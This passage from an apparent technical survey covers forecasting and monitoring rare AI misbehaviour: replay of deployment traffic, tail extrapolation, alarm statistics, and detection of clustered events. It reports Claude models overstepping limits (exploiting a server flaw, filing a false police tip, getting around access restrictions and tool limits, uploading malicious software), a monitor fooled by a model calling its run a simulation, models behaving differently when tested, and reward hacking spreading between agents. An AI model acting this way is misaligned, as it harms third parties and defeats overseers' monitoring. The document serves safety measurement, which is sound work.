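The environment is an even greater problem for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. In a trial on about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding runs, a second language model imitated the tools. It could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A GPT-5.4 judge compared each simulated run with the real one and picked the wrong one as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these aids the figure was 11.6%. A run can look realistic and still contain rare actions at the wrong rate, so comparing the rates directly is better evidence. In a replay of GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the actual ones.

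A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Replay also reduces this problem, which larger samples can't fix. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 99% of runs in each group of standard evaluations.

Even a perfect replay would be forecasting a rate that changes after release. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt during each deployment may partly explain this.

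Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that these forecasts were worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where use of the models now differs most from the old conversations.

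### The lowest rate that counting can measure

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This threshold matches the size of the samples from the earlier models. But at that rate, a replay of that size would contain only one event on average, and 37% of replays would contain none. If a replay contains no events, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about 1 in 67,000. The behaviour would have to occur about once in 2,000 messages to supply the 100 events needed for a 10% error.

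The limit is also higher for misbehaviour that nobody has defined in advance, because an automatic search may overlook a single example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. For the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they calculated a threshold of 2.86 in 100,000, or about 1 in 35,000, allowing for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic. It found calculator hacking, which was new at the time, when run retrospectively on the replay for GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and a fairly common behaviour.

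All of these limits are far above the rates that matter for catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Anthropic's forecasting method uses each query's elicitation probability p, which is often small but above zero, so even queries that haven't failed provide information. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities grow fairly regularly as the number of queries increases.

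They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A p of one in a million gives ψ = −2.63, 1% gives −1.53, 50% gives 0.37 and 90% gives 2.25. The conversion spreads out probabilities near 1 as well as those near 0, and no extrapolated score can correspond to a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line,

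log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is an exponential tail, the case in which the tail index ξ is 0. Fixing ξ avoids the large errors that come from estimating it, but the forecast is wrong if the true tail has another shape. The researchers' main argument for a straight line is an analogy with the way a model's training loss falls as computing power grows, so the case for it is mostly empirical.

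They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a test of m queries, the i-th highest score gets an estimated share of i/(m + 1). To find the score Q that one query in n exceeds, set S(Q) to 1/n:

−log n = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper gives the result as −(log n − b)/a, but this does not follow from the previous line and appears to be a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the plus sign. The corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q)).

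The researchers forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is the probability that corresponds to Q.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%. The forecast is S at the score for τ.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once, or 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

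Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a = −3.32 and b = −11.98. For 100,000 queries, Q = −(11.51 − 11.98)/(−3.32) = −0.14, so the forecast for the highest elicitation probability is 32%. The table gives the results for other numbers of queries.

| Queries | Q | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% |
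| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 56% |

With these numbers, the highest probability rises to its square root each time the number of queries increases tenfold. For 1,000 queries, the printed formula would give 99.7%, but the line fitted to the test itself gives 1%.

By the same line, about 1 in 540,000 queries would have an elicitation probability above 50%. The ten riskiest of 100,000 queries would have elicitation probabilities from roughly 32% down to 10%. The aggregate risk from those ten alone, meaning the chance of at least one occurrence, is 85%. But if the line also describes the less risky queries, a test with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have only about a 2% chance of showing the behaviour.

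Ten points don't determine a slope well. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the relative error in a is likely to be 30% or more. Tilting the line by that much around its value at 1,000 queries moves the forecast for 100,000 queries from 32% to as low as 21% or as high as 53%. That uncertainty is tolerable for deciding whether a model needs more work, but the range widens if the starting probability is smaller.

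### How accurate the line was

The researchers tested the method on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous information. For each kind, another model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to make forecasts for larger sets. In most experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. They could calculate p without sampling any answers.

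They compared the line with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal curve to all the scores in the test set. This is a bulk-weighted method, because typical queries determine the curve's mean and standard deviation, which in turn determine its tail. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

| Measure | Line through the ten highest | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
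| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The normal curve underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time, and the line did so 34% of the time. Underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating because it may lead a developer to release a model that needs more work. The gap between the methods is largest for behaviour frequency because a moderate error in a score becomes a very large error in the estimate of how rare that score is.

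The line's forecasts are still rough. Although 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In absolute terms, the average errors were below 0.02, presumably because most of the probabilities were tiny. These averages don't distinguish serious errors from ones that may not matter, such as a thousandfold error in a probability of one in a trillion.

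The probability of one fixed sentence also understates the danger, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked each answer for a keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 75% of the time.

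Another experiment tested ordinary use instead of attacks. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business might give a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They looked at cases in which no test prompt made the misaligned answer the likelier one. For the highest probability, the line and the normal curve had similar average errors, 0.14 and 0.18. For the share of prompts that would make the misaligned answer likelier, the line was off by about 1 order of magnitude and the normal curve by about 4. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does as an agent.

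These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. The extra distance is small on a logarithmic plot, but the plot can't show whether a rare kind of query will appear at those larger numbers.

### Forecasts for unseen queries without a fitted tail

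Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance sampling estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They also did without the straight line. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, and future queries are independent draws from the same source, the chance that the worst of n future queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of the test queries have an elicitation probability above 10%, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries will also be above 10% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

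The team tested this on the 7,725 reworded requests described earlier, which include 25 wordings of each original request. They put a random 30% in the test set and used the rest as the deployment. The forecasts were close to the results. But because the split was random, nearly every query in the deployment had other wordings of the same request in the test set. The experiment therefore shows that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works for new requests.

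If no test query exceeds a threshold τ, F(τ) is 1 and the formula's forecast is zero, however many new queries there are. But with about 2,300 test queries, the true share exceeding τ could still be as high as 0.13% by the rule of three, which would give 1,000 new queries a 73% chance of including at least one. A developer could use F for thresholds that several test queries exceed, and a fitted line for higher ones.

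### When the line fails, and training a model to fit it

Schwarzer and Niekum divided the error in Anthropic's line into three parts. One is random noise, whose distribution differs between models only in scale. The usual estimate tends to understate how rare each top score is, which makes the forecasts too high on average. This may be why Anthropic's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

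Another part of the error comes from curvature. If the tail thins out faster than an exponential, the line is too high at large n, and if it thins out more slowly, the line is too low. The remaining part appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds and can be far too low. In tests on toxic WildChat prompts, one set of 250 gave a forecast for Qwen3-0.6B 1.8 orders of magnitude below the actual value.

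If the common queries carry no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't fix the last problem, so Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, fitted the line to the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the line's error on the deployment set.

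A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early version of the training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore lets a query's score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

One test of the method used a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, or about 8 for the error itself. Training the model only to leak less lowered the worst-case risk about as much, but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

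The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the squared error 14-fold, and ordinary training for higher reward reduced it 15-fold. Correcting the forecasts with a formula learned from the training tasks increased these reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

A version designed to change the model as little as possible achieved smaller reductions, by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. This version might suit a developer who wants a better forecast for a model that is otherwise finished.

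The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the training sets contained the same rare kinds of input as the final tests. That overlap limits the method's value for forecasting catastrophes, because a developer who already has examples of the dangerous inputs can test the model on them directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful when someone needs many forecasts from small test sets, such as when new groups of tasks arrive during deployment.

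Training on any risk score can also make the score less informative. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 sampled replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

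### Using counts and extrapolation together

Both approaches assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Replay better meets this assumption because its queries are real. It also needs a faithful environment, as the error on calculator hacking shows, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. Extrapolation needs a straight tail and an elicitation probability for each query, and the published tests used mostly artificial queries from a single source.

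A replay measures the failure rate over all traffic, whether the failures are spread thinly or come from a few questions. Worst-query risk singles out the riskiest question, which may be easier to fix.

A developer could combine the two by extrapolating from replayed conversations. Sampling 100 answers for each of 200,000 conversations would take 20 million answers, but fitting the line requires only the ten highest elicitation probabilities. Anthropic suggests that developers stop sampling early from queries that are unlikely to be among the highest. Developers can't decide when to stop from the answers alone, since a query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually not produce the behaviour in its first few dozen answers. They would have to select the conversations worth sampling further using a measure that takes little compute, such as the probability that the answer begins with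 compliance. Importance sampling could then reduce the compute needed to measure the elicitation probabilities of those conversations.

The developer could also check the line before relying on it, by fitting it to 2,000 of the conversations and comparing its forecast with the other 198,000. They could then extend it from 200,000 to 20 million only if it had held over the first hundredfold increase. Passing this check would make the forecast for 20 million more credible, but it would still be uncertain, because a kind of conversation that occurs once in a million would probably be missing from all 200,000.

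## Alarms on live traffic

A developer can make a forecast once, before release, but a monitor on live traffic has to keep deciding whether to raise an alarm. Harmless interactions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. Each new look at the data also adds another chance of error.

### Base rates

Suppose a service handles 100 million interactions a day and one in a million is dangerous, which makes 100 dangerous interactions a day. A monitor with a power of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

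precision = εc / [εc + (1 − ε)f],

where ε is the rate of dangerous interactions, c is the monitor's power and f is its false positive rate. Here it is 0.09%, so reviewers would read about 1,100 flagged interactions for every real case.

Higher power would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 dangerous interactions would still raise 100,000 false alarms. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million for half the alarms to be real. An extreme value fit could be used to set a threshold for that rate, but the monitor would lose some power.

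A second check is often a better solution. It runs only on the 100,090 flagged interactions, so the developer can use a slower and more capable model. If it has the same power and false positive rate as the first check, and their errors are independent, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. Reviewers then read about two flagged interactions for each real case they find, but the system misses nine more real cases a day.

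Independence here means that the harmless interactions that set off the first check are no more likely than other harmless ones to set off the second. This is rarely true, because the first check flags the harmless interactions that look most dangerous, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a security engineer's question about an exploit, and these are hard for any monitor reading the same text to classify. The table shows what happens if the second check still catches 90% of the real cases but repeats more of the first check's false alarms.

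| Share of false alarms repeated | False alarms left per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.16% |

A developer can measure this overlap without labelling anything. More than 99.9% of the first check's flags are false alarms, so the share of all its flags that the second check also raises is almost exactly the share of its false alarms that the second check repeats. The overlap should be smaller between checks that use different kinds of evidence, such as the text of a conversation and a log of network connections.

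### Which figure to report

The AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) is a poor guide to alarms because it averages a monitor's power over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and rates below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001 to that average.

The AUROC can also rank the worse of two monitors higher. Suppose the scores for harmless interactions follow a standard normal distribution on both monitors. On monitor A, the scores for dangerous interactions follow the same distribution shifted up by 2. Monitor B scores 70% of dangerous interactions far above any harmless one, but can't distinguish the other 30% from harmless traffic.

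| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Power at a 10% false positive rate | 76% | 73% |
| Power at 1% | 37% | 70% |
| Power at 0.1% | 14% | 70% |
| Power at 1 in a million | 0.3% | 70% |

Monitor A has the higher AUROC because it does slightly better at false positive rates that are too high for any large service to use. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, monitor A catches 14 of the day's 100 dangerous interactions and monitor B catches 70.

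The useful measure of a statistic is its power at the false positive rate the developer will use, which depends on how many flags people can review. If reviewers can read 1,000 flags from 100 million interactions a day, that rate is 1 in 100,000. The developer can easily check the rate on live traffic because nearly all the flags are false, so the share of traffic flagged closely estimates it.

Power is harder to measure because it requires known dangerous cases. If a monitor catches 18 out of 20, its estimated power is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. The interval applies only to dangerous interactions like those 20.

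### Repeated looks at the same stream

Per-item alarms can flag individual interactions, but a developer also needs to know whether the traffic as a whole is changing. Running a population test every day at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If each test uses all the data collected so far, successive tests share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. The chance of at least one is still about 37% after 100 tests, and it approaches certainty as testing continues.

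A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, allows for repeated looks by building up evidence over time. Let zₜ be the mean score on day t, measured in standard deviations from its usual value. The CUSUM starts at 0 and updates daily:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

A CUSUM chart keeps a running sum S. Each day it adds that day's value minus an allowance k, sets S to 0 if the result is negative, and raises an alarm if S exceeds a limit h. The allowance is usually half the shift the developer wants to detect. With k = 0.5, the values 0.2, 1.1, −0.4, 1.6 and 1.3 give S = 0, 0.6, 0, 1.1 and 1.9. Small rises on several days can add up to an alarm even if none would be significant alone, and the floor at 0 stops a long quiet period from hiding a later change. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, false alarms come about 940 days apart on average, if the daily values are independent and normally distributed.

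Daily counts work poorly for very rare events because most of the counts are zero. A time-between-events chart instead records the time until the next incident, or the next few. If incidents occur independently at an average of λ₀ per day, the gap between them has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ₀ days, and an unusually short gap suggests that the rate has risen. A single gap is very noisy, so it is usually better to measure the total time over several incidents.

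An e-process is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is never negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, meaning any moment chosen using only the data seen so far. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α, however often the developer checks it. The betting test of Richter and colleagues, described earlier, is an e-process with α = 5%, so its alarm level is 20.

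For incidents, suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in the daily average from λ₀ to λ₁. If cₜ incidents occur on day t, the e-process becomes

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ · (λ₁/λ₀)^(cₜ) · e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)).

With λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 1, each incident multiplies the evidence by 10 and each day multiplies it by e^(−0.9), or about 0.41. The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm holds only if λ₀, the normal rate, is correct. If the normal rate were 0.2 a day, the limit would rise to about 20%. Thirty days of records would contain about three incidents at the lower rate and six at the higher, too few to tell the two rates apart.

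### A slow drift and a sudden jump

This comparison of the methods uses the same service of 100 million interactions a day. Its daily mean score has a standard deviation of 0.01 because traffic differs from day to day. Reviewers confirm one severe incident every ten days on average, or one in a billion interactions. In the slow drift, the mean score rises by 0.001 a day and the incident rate stays the same. In the jump, the incident rate rises tenfold overnight, to one a day.

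The CUSUM uses the settings given above. The other charts' limits are set to give the same average of about 940 days between false alarms, except for the single e-processes, which alarm at 20. All the e-processes use the daily mean to detect the drift, betting on a shift of one standard deviation, and the incidents to detect the jump. The drift delays are calculated without random noise, and the jump delays are approximate averages.

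| Method | Delay on slow drift | Delay on jump |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the daily mean | 15 days | No useful alarm |
| Gap between two incidents | No useful alarm | 11 days |
| Time taken by three incidents | No useful alarm | 5 days |
| E-process started on the day of the change | 14 days | 3 days |
| E-process started 100 days earlier | 38 days | 50 days |
| New e-process every day, all added together | 15 days | 5 days |

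The drift moves the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation a day. The CUSUM starts to grow after five days, when the shift passes k, and reaches its limit ten days later. The jump adds only 0.9 incidents a day among 100 million interactions, which changes the mean by far less than its normal variation.

The three-incident chart raises an alarm when a group of three incidents arrives within 6.8 days. This happens for only 3.2% of groups at the normal rate and 97% after the jump, although the group in progress when the jump happens will often have already taken too long to trigger an alarm. A chart that checks each gap between incidents needs a limit of 2.6 hours to keep false alarms equally rare, and even after the jump only one gap in ten is that short.

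Such charts need confirmed incidents, so their real delay includes the time needed to review each case. Counting raw flags would avoid this wait, but the monitor's 100,000 false flags a day vary by at least 316 by chance alone, which would hide the extra incidents.

The e-process detects the jump in about three days if it starts when the jump happens. But during a quiet period its logarithm falls by about 0.67 a day, so after 100 quiet days it has fallen by 67. After the jump, the logarithm rises by about 1.4 a day and takes 50 days to reach the alarm level. A guarantee that covers all future time therefore slows detection when changes come late.

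Starting a new e-process every day and adding them together removes most of this delay. If the alarm is set to go off when the sum reaches 940, the average time to a false alarm is at least 940 days. But, as with the CUSUM, a false alarm will eventually come. With an average of 940 days, the chance of one within a year is about 32%. For a monitor that runs indefinitely, accepting that risk is usually better than waiting 50 days to detect a tenfold rise in severe incidents.

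### Tests on language models in 2026

Repeated looks also happen inside a single response, if a monitor checks it after every step. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether a simple threshold can handle them as well as an e-process. A second model estimates at every step how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below λ. To set λ, the developer takes n safe outputs and finds the share R that would trigger an alarm at any step. The threshold is the highest λ for which

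nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target false positive rate for whole outputs. Because R counts an alarm at any step, it already accounts for the repeated looks. Like the conformal thresholds described earlier, this one requires new outputs to come from the same source as the calibration outputs, and a very low α requires a very large n. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate below α for all but a small share of calibration sets.

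Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with two versions of the e-valuator, a method that estimates the distribution of the safety signal at each step and builds an e-process from it. On mathematics problems, the thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions, but much later. Part of the difference in timing may arise because the study averages delay only over the wrong solutions that a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches harder cases late will look slower.

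One e-valuator exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B, a small open model. So the guarantee of an e-process can fail in practice, possibly because the method has to estimate the distributions.

The quality of the safety signal mattered more than the choice of alarm rule. Power was close to 100% on one set of harmful exchanges, where the second model had been trained to judge unfinished text, but stayed below 80% on another, where the second model was a general-purpose safety classifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the second model with the generating model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute, power on the mathematics problems fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate of around 30%. That comparison used target false alarm rates from 5% to 50%. Even at 5%, a service with 100 million interactions a day would interrupt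 about five million harmless ones, so the results provide little evidence about alarms for catastrophic behaviour.

Gradual decline within one conversation was harder to detect. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 100-turn tasks, such as keeping a budget or tracking warehouse stock, in which every turn had an exact correct answer. In one condition, the model received only a verified summary of the current state and the new message, and the questions became harder at set points. A CUSUM on the model's accuracy, averaged over 20 turns, detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B, counting only alarms within 33 turns of a change.

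The detector's design explains some of the misses. It needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the next 20 values, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM that used each turn's result directly. With Llama-3 70B, it detected 14 of the 18 drifting conversations, but it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations in which the difficulty never changed. Both versions used the correct answers, which a live service wouldn't have.

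A single conversation also contains too little data. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a window can reliably reveal. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, it is

δ ≈ (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√(mW),

where W is the number of turns in the window, m is the number of conversations pooled together, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the change. The table gives the result for a starting accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns. The last column divides the 5% among 67 successive looks.

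| Conversations pooled | Smallest drop, one look | Smallest drop, 67 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

The actual drops were 10 to 30 points, so a single conversation was usually too short to show them. When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, a CUSUM detected every kind of drift with both models. However, Şenol had only two pooled streams per model for checking false alarms, and one of the four raised an alarm. Even two streams without an alarm would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78%.

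Pooling conversations helps detect a decline that affects many of them at once, but it is much less useful for catching a behaviour that occurs once in a million turns, because 18 conversations of 20 turns each give only 360 chances to see it.

Accuracy fell much more when the models were given the full conversation, including their own earlier answers. It dropped from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, even when the questions didn't get harder, which left no normal period for a detector to use as a reference. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell, so a monitor that treated consistent answers as a sign of health would have registered an improvement.

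### Incidents at Anthropic

Published incidents show how long a rare action can go unnoticed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
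- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

One of the forms was a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in the police form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

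A single false tip would not show up on a chart of average scores, and a time-between-events chart needs at least two incidents to measure a gap. Preventing the submission would have required a per-item alarm that could block the form before the model sent it. The police spam filter stopped the tip from reaching investigators but gave Anthropic no warning.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a separate investigation that searched for such events afterwards. It covered four incidents, comprising seven test runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

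Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The automated search that collected those transcripts had missed some, including one from an incident in January. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI models. A better statistic or a lower threshold could not have caught the January incident, because its transcript was not in the first scan.

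The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The seven runs amount to about one in 69 million transcripts. If Claude's review had a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would have flagged about 9,200 harmless transcripts, compared with 481,000 if it had reviewed all 481 million. The initial scan checked for a connection, while Claude judged what the model did with it, so their errors should overlap less than those of two models judging the same behaviour.

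Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search would find others. At 95% confidence, four successes out of four are compatible with a power as low as 47%, and the investigators already knew what these incidents looked like.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents it had studied in depth, and the cybersecurity classifiers on one of its released models would have stopped all three. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm. A second monitor reading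 the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake, so missed cases can overlap just as false alarms do.

New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours, although Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so even an alarm that took an hour to reach a person could have left time to intervene in many of them.

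## Clustered events, new kinds of failure and changed conditions

The seven runs in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems belonged to only four incidents, so the events were clustered. Most of the formulas in earlier sections assume that events are independent, that the score ranks dangerous behaviour high, and that future conditions will resemble past ones. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a tail statistic can be badly misleading even when the data look normal.

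### Many runs of few situations

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to react alike to the same trigger, such as a confusing error message in a popular program. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 runs. In 300,000 independent tests, the expected number of events is 3 and the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or 5%. If the developer instead runs 3,000 situations 100 times each, and all 100 runs of a situation turn out the same way, there are only 3,000 independent chances to see the behaviour, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.03), or 97%.

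The effective sample size is therefore 3,000, not 300,000. Usually the runs of one situation are only partly alike. If each situation has m runs and any two of them have a correlation of r, the effective size for estimating a rate is n/[1 + (m − 1)r], where n is the total number of runs. With m = 100, a correlation of 0.1 gives 300,000 runs an effective size of about 27,500.

Extreme value theory describes clustering with the extremal index θ, which is 1 divided by the average number of exceedances in a cluster. According to *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016), if the expected number of exceedances is τ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−θτ). Independent events have θ = 1, and the clusters of 100 in the example have θ = 0.01, which again gives 97%. In an intermediate case, 1 situation in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, but only in 10% of runs. The overall rate is still 1 in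 100,000, but clusters average ten events, so θ = 0.1 and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.3), or 74%.

*Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes a simple estimate of θ, the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances. For Anthropic's incidents this gives 4/7, or 0.57. The developer needs a rule for what counts as one cluster. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) uses a common rule that puts two consecutive exceedances in the same cluster if they are fewer than r observations apart. For AI traffic, a shared customer, web page or tool may be a better guide than closeness in time.

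In structural engineering, assuming independence overestimates the highest load, so the error is on the safe side. The same assumption is risky when a safety test finds no dangerous behaviour, because it overstates the chance that the behaviour would have appeared. Clustering also affects when dangerous interactions occur after release. The service described earlier has 100 million interactions a day, of which 100 are dangerous on average. If the dangerous ones come in clusters of 1,000, about nine days in ten have none.

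Testers can correct for this by counting situations instead of runs and using the testing budget on new situations. Running 300,000 different situations once each would bring the chance of never seeing the behaviour back to 5%, if the situations are independent. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring the elicitation probability of a request already known to be risky. Nobody can measure how a behaviour clusters before it has occurred, and milder events may cluster differently.

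Anthropic withheld the full results of a Claude Haiku 4.5 test suite on blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, according to the model's system card, which Willison (2025) quotes. The suite consisted of many similar variants of only three core scenarios, and the model often remarked that it was being tested. If all variants of a scenario had the same outcome, a clean result on all three scenarios would be compatible with misbehaviour in up to 63% of such scenarios.

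### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also cause one another's failures. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

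When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment directly set the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
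| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the results in the table, because cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned.

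Testing agents one at a time, however often, can't estimate the rate in a team like this. Suppose each cheat leads to R further cheats on average. If R is below 1, a first cheat starts a cluster of 1/(1 − R) cheats on average, or ten when R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the cheating can continue until no agents are left to copy it, and θ can't be estimated from small clusters.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In teams where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A per-item alarm might therefore need to keep flagged work out of the shared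 record, though Vaid did not test this.

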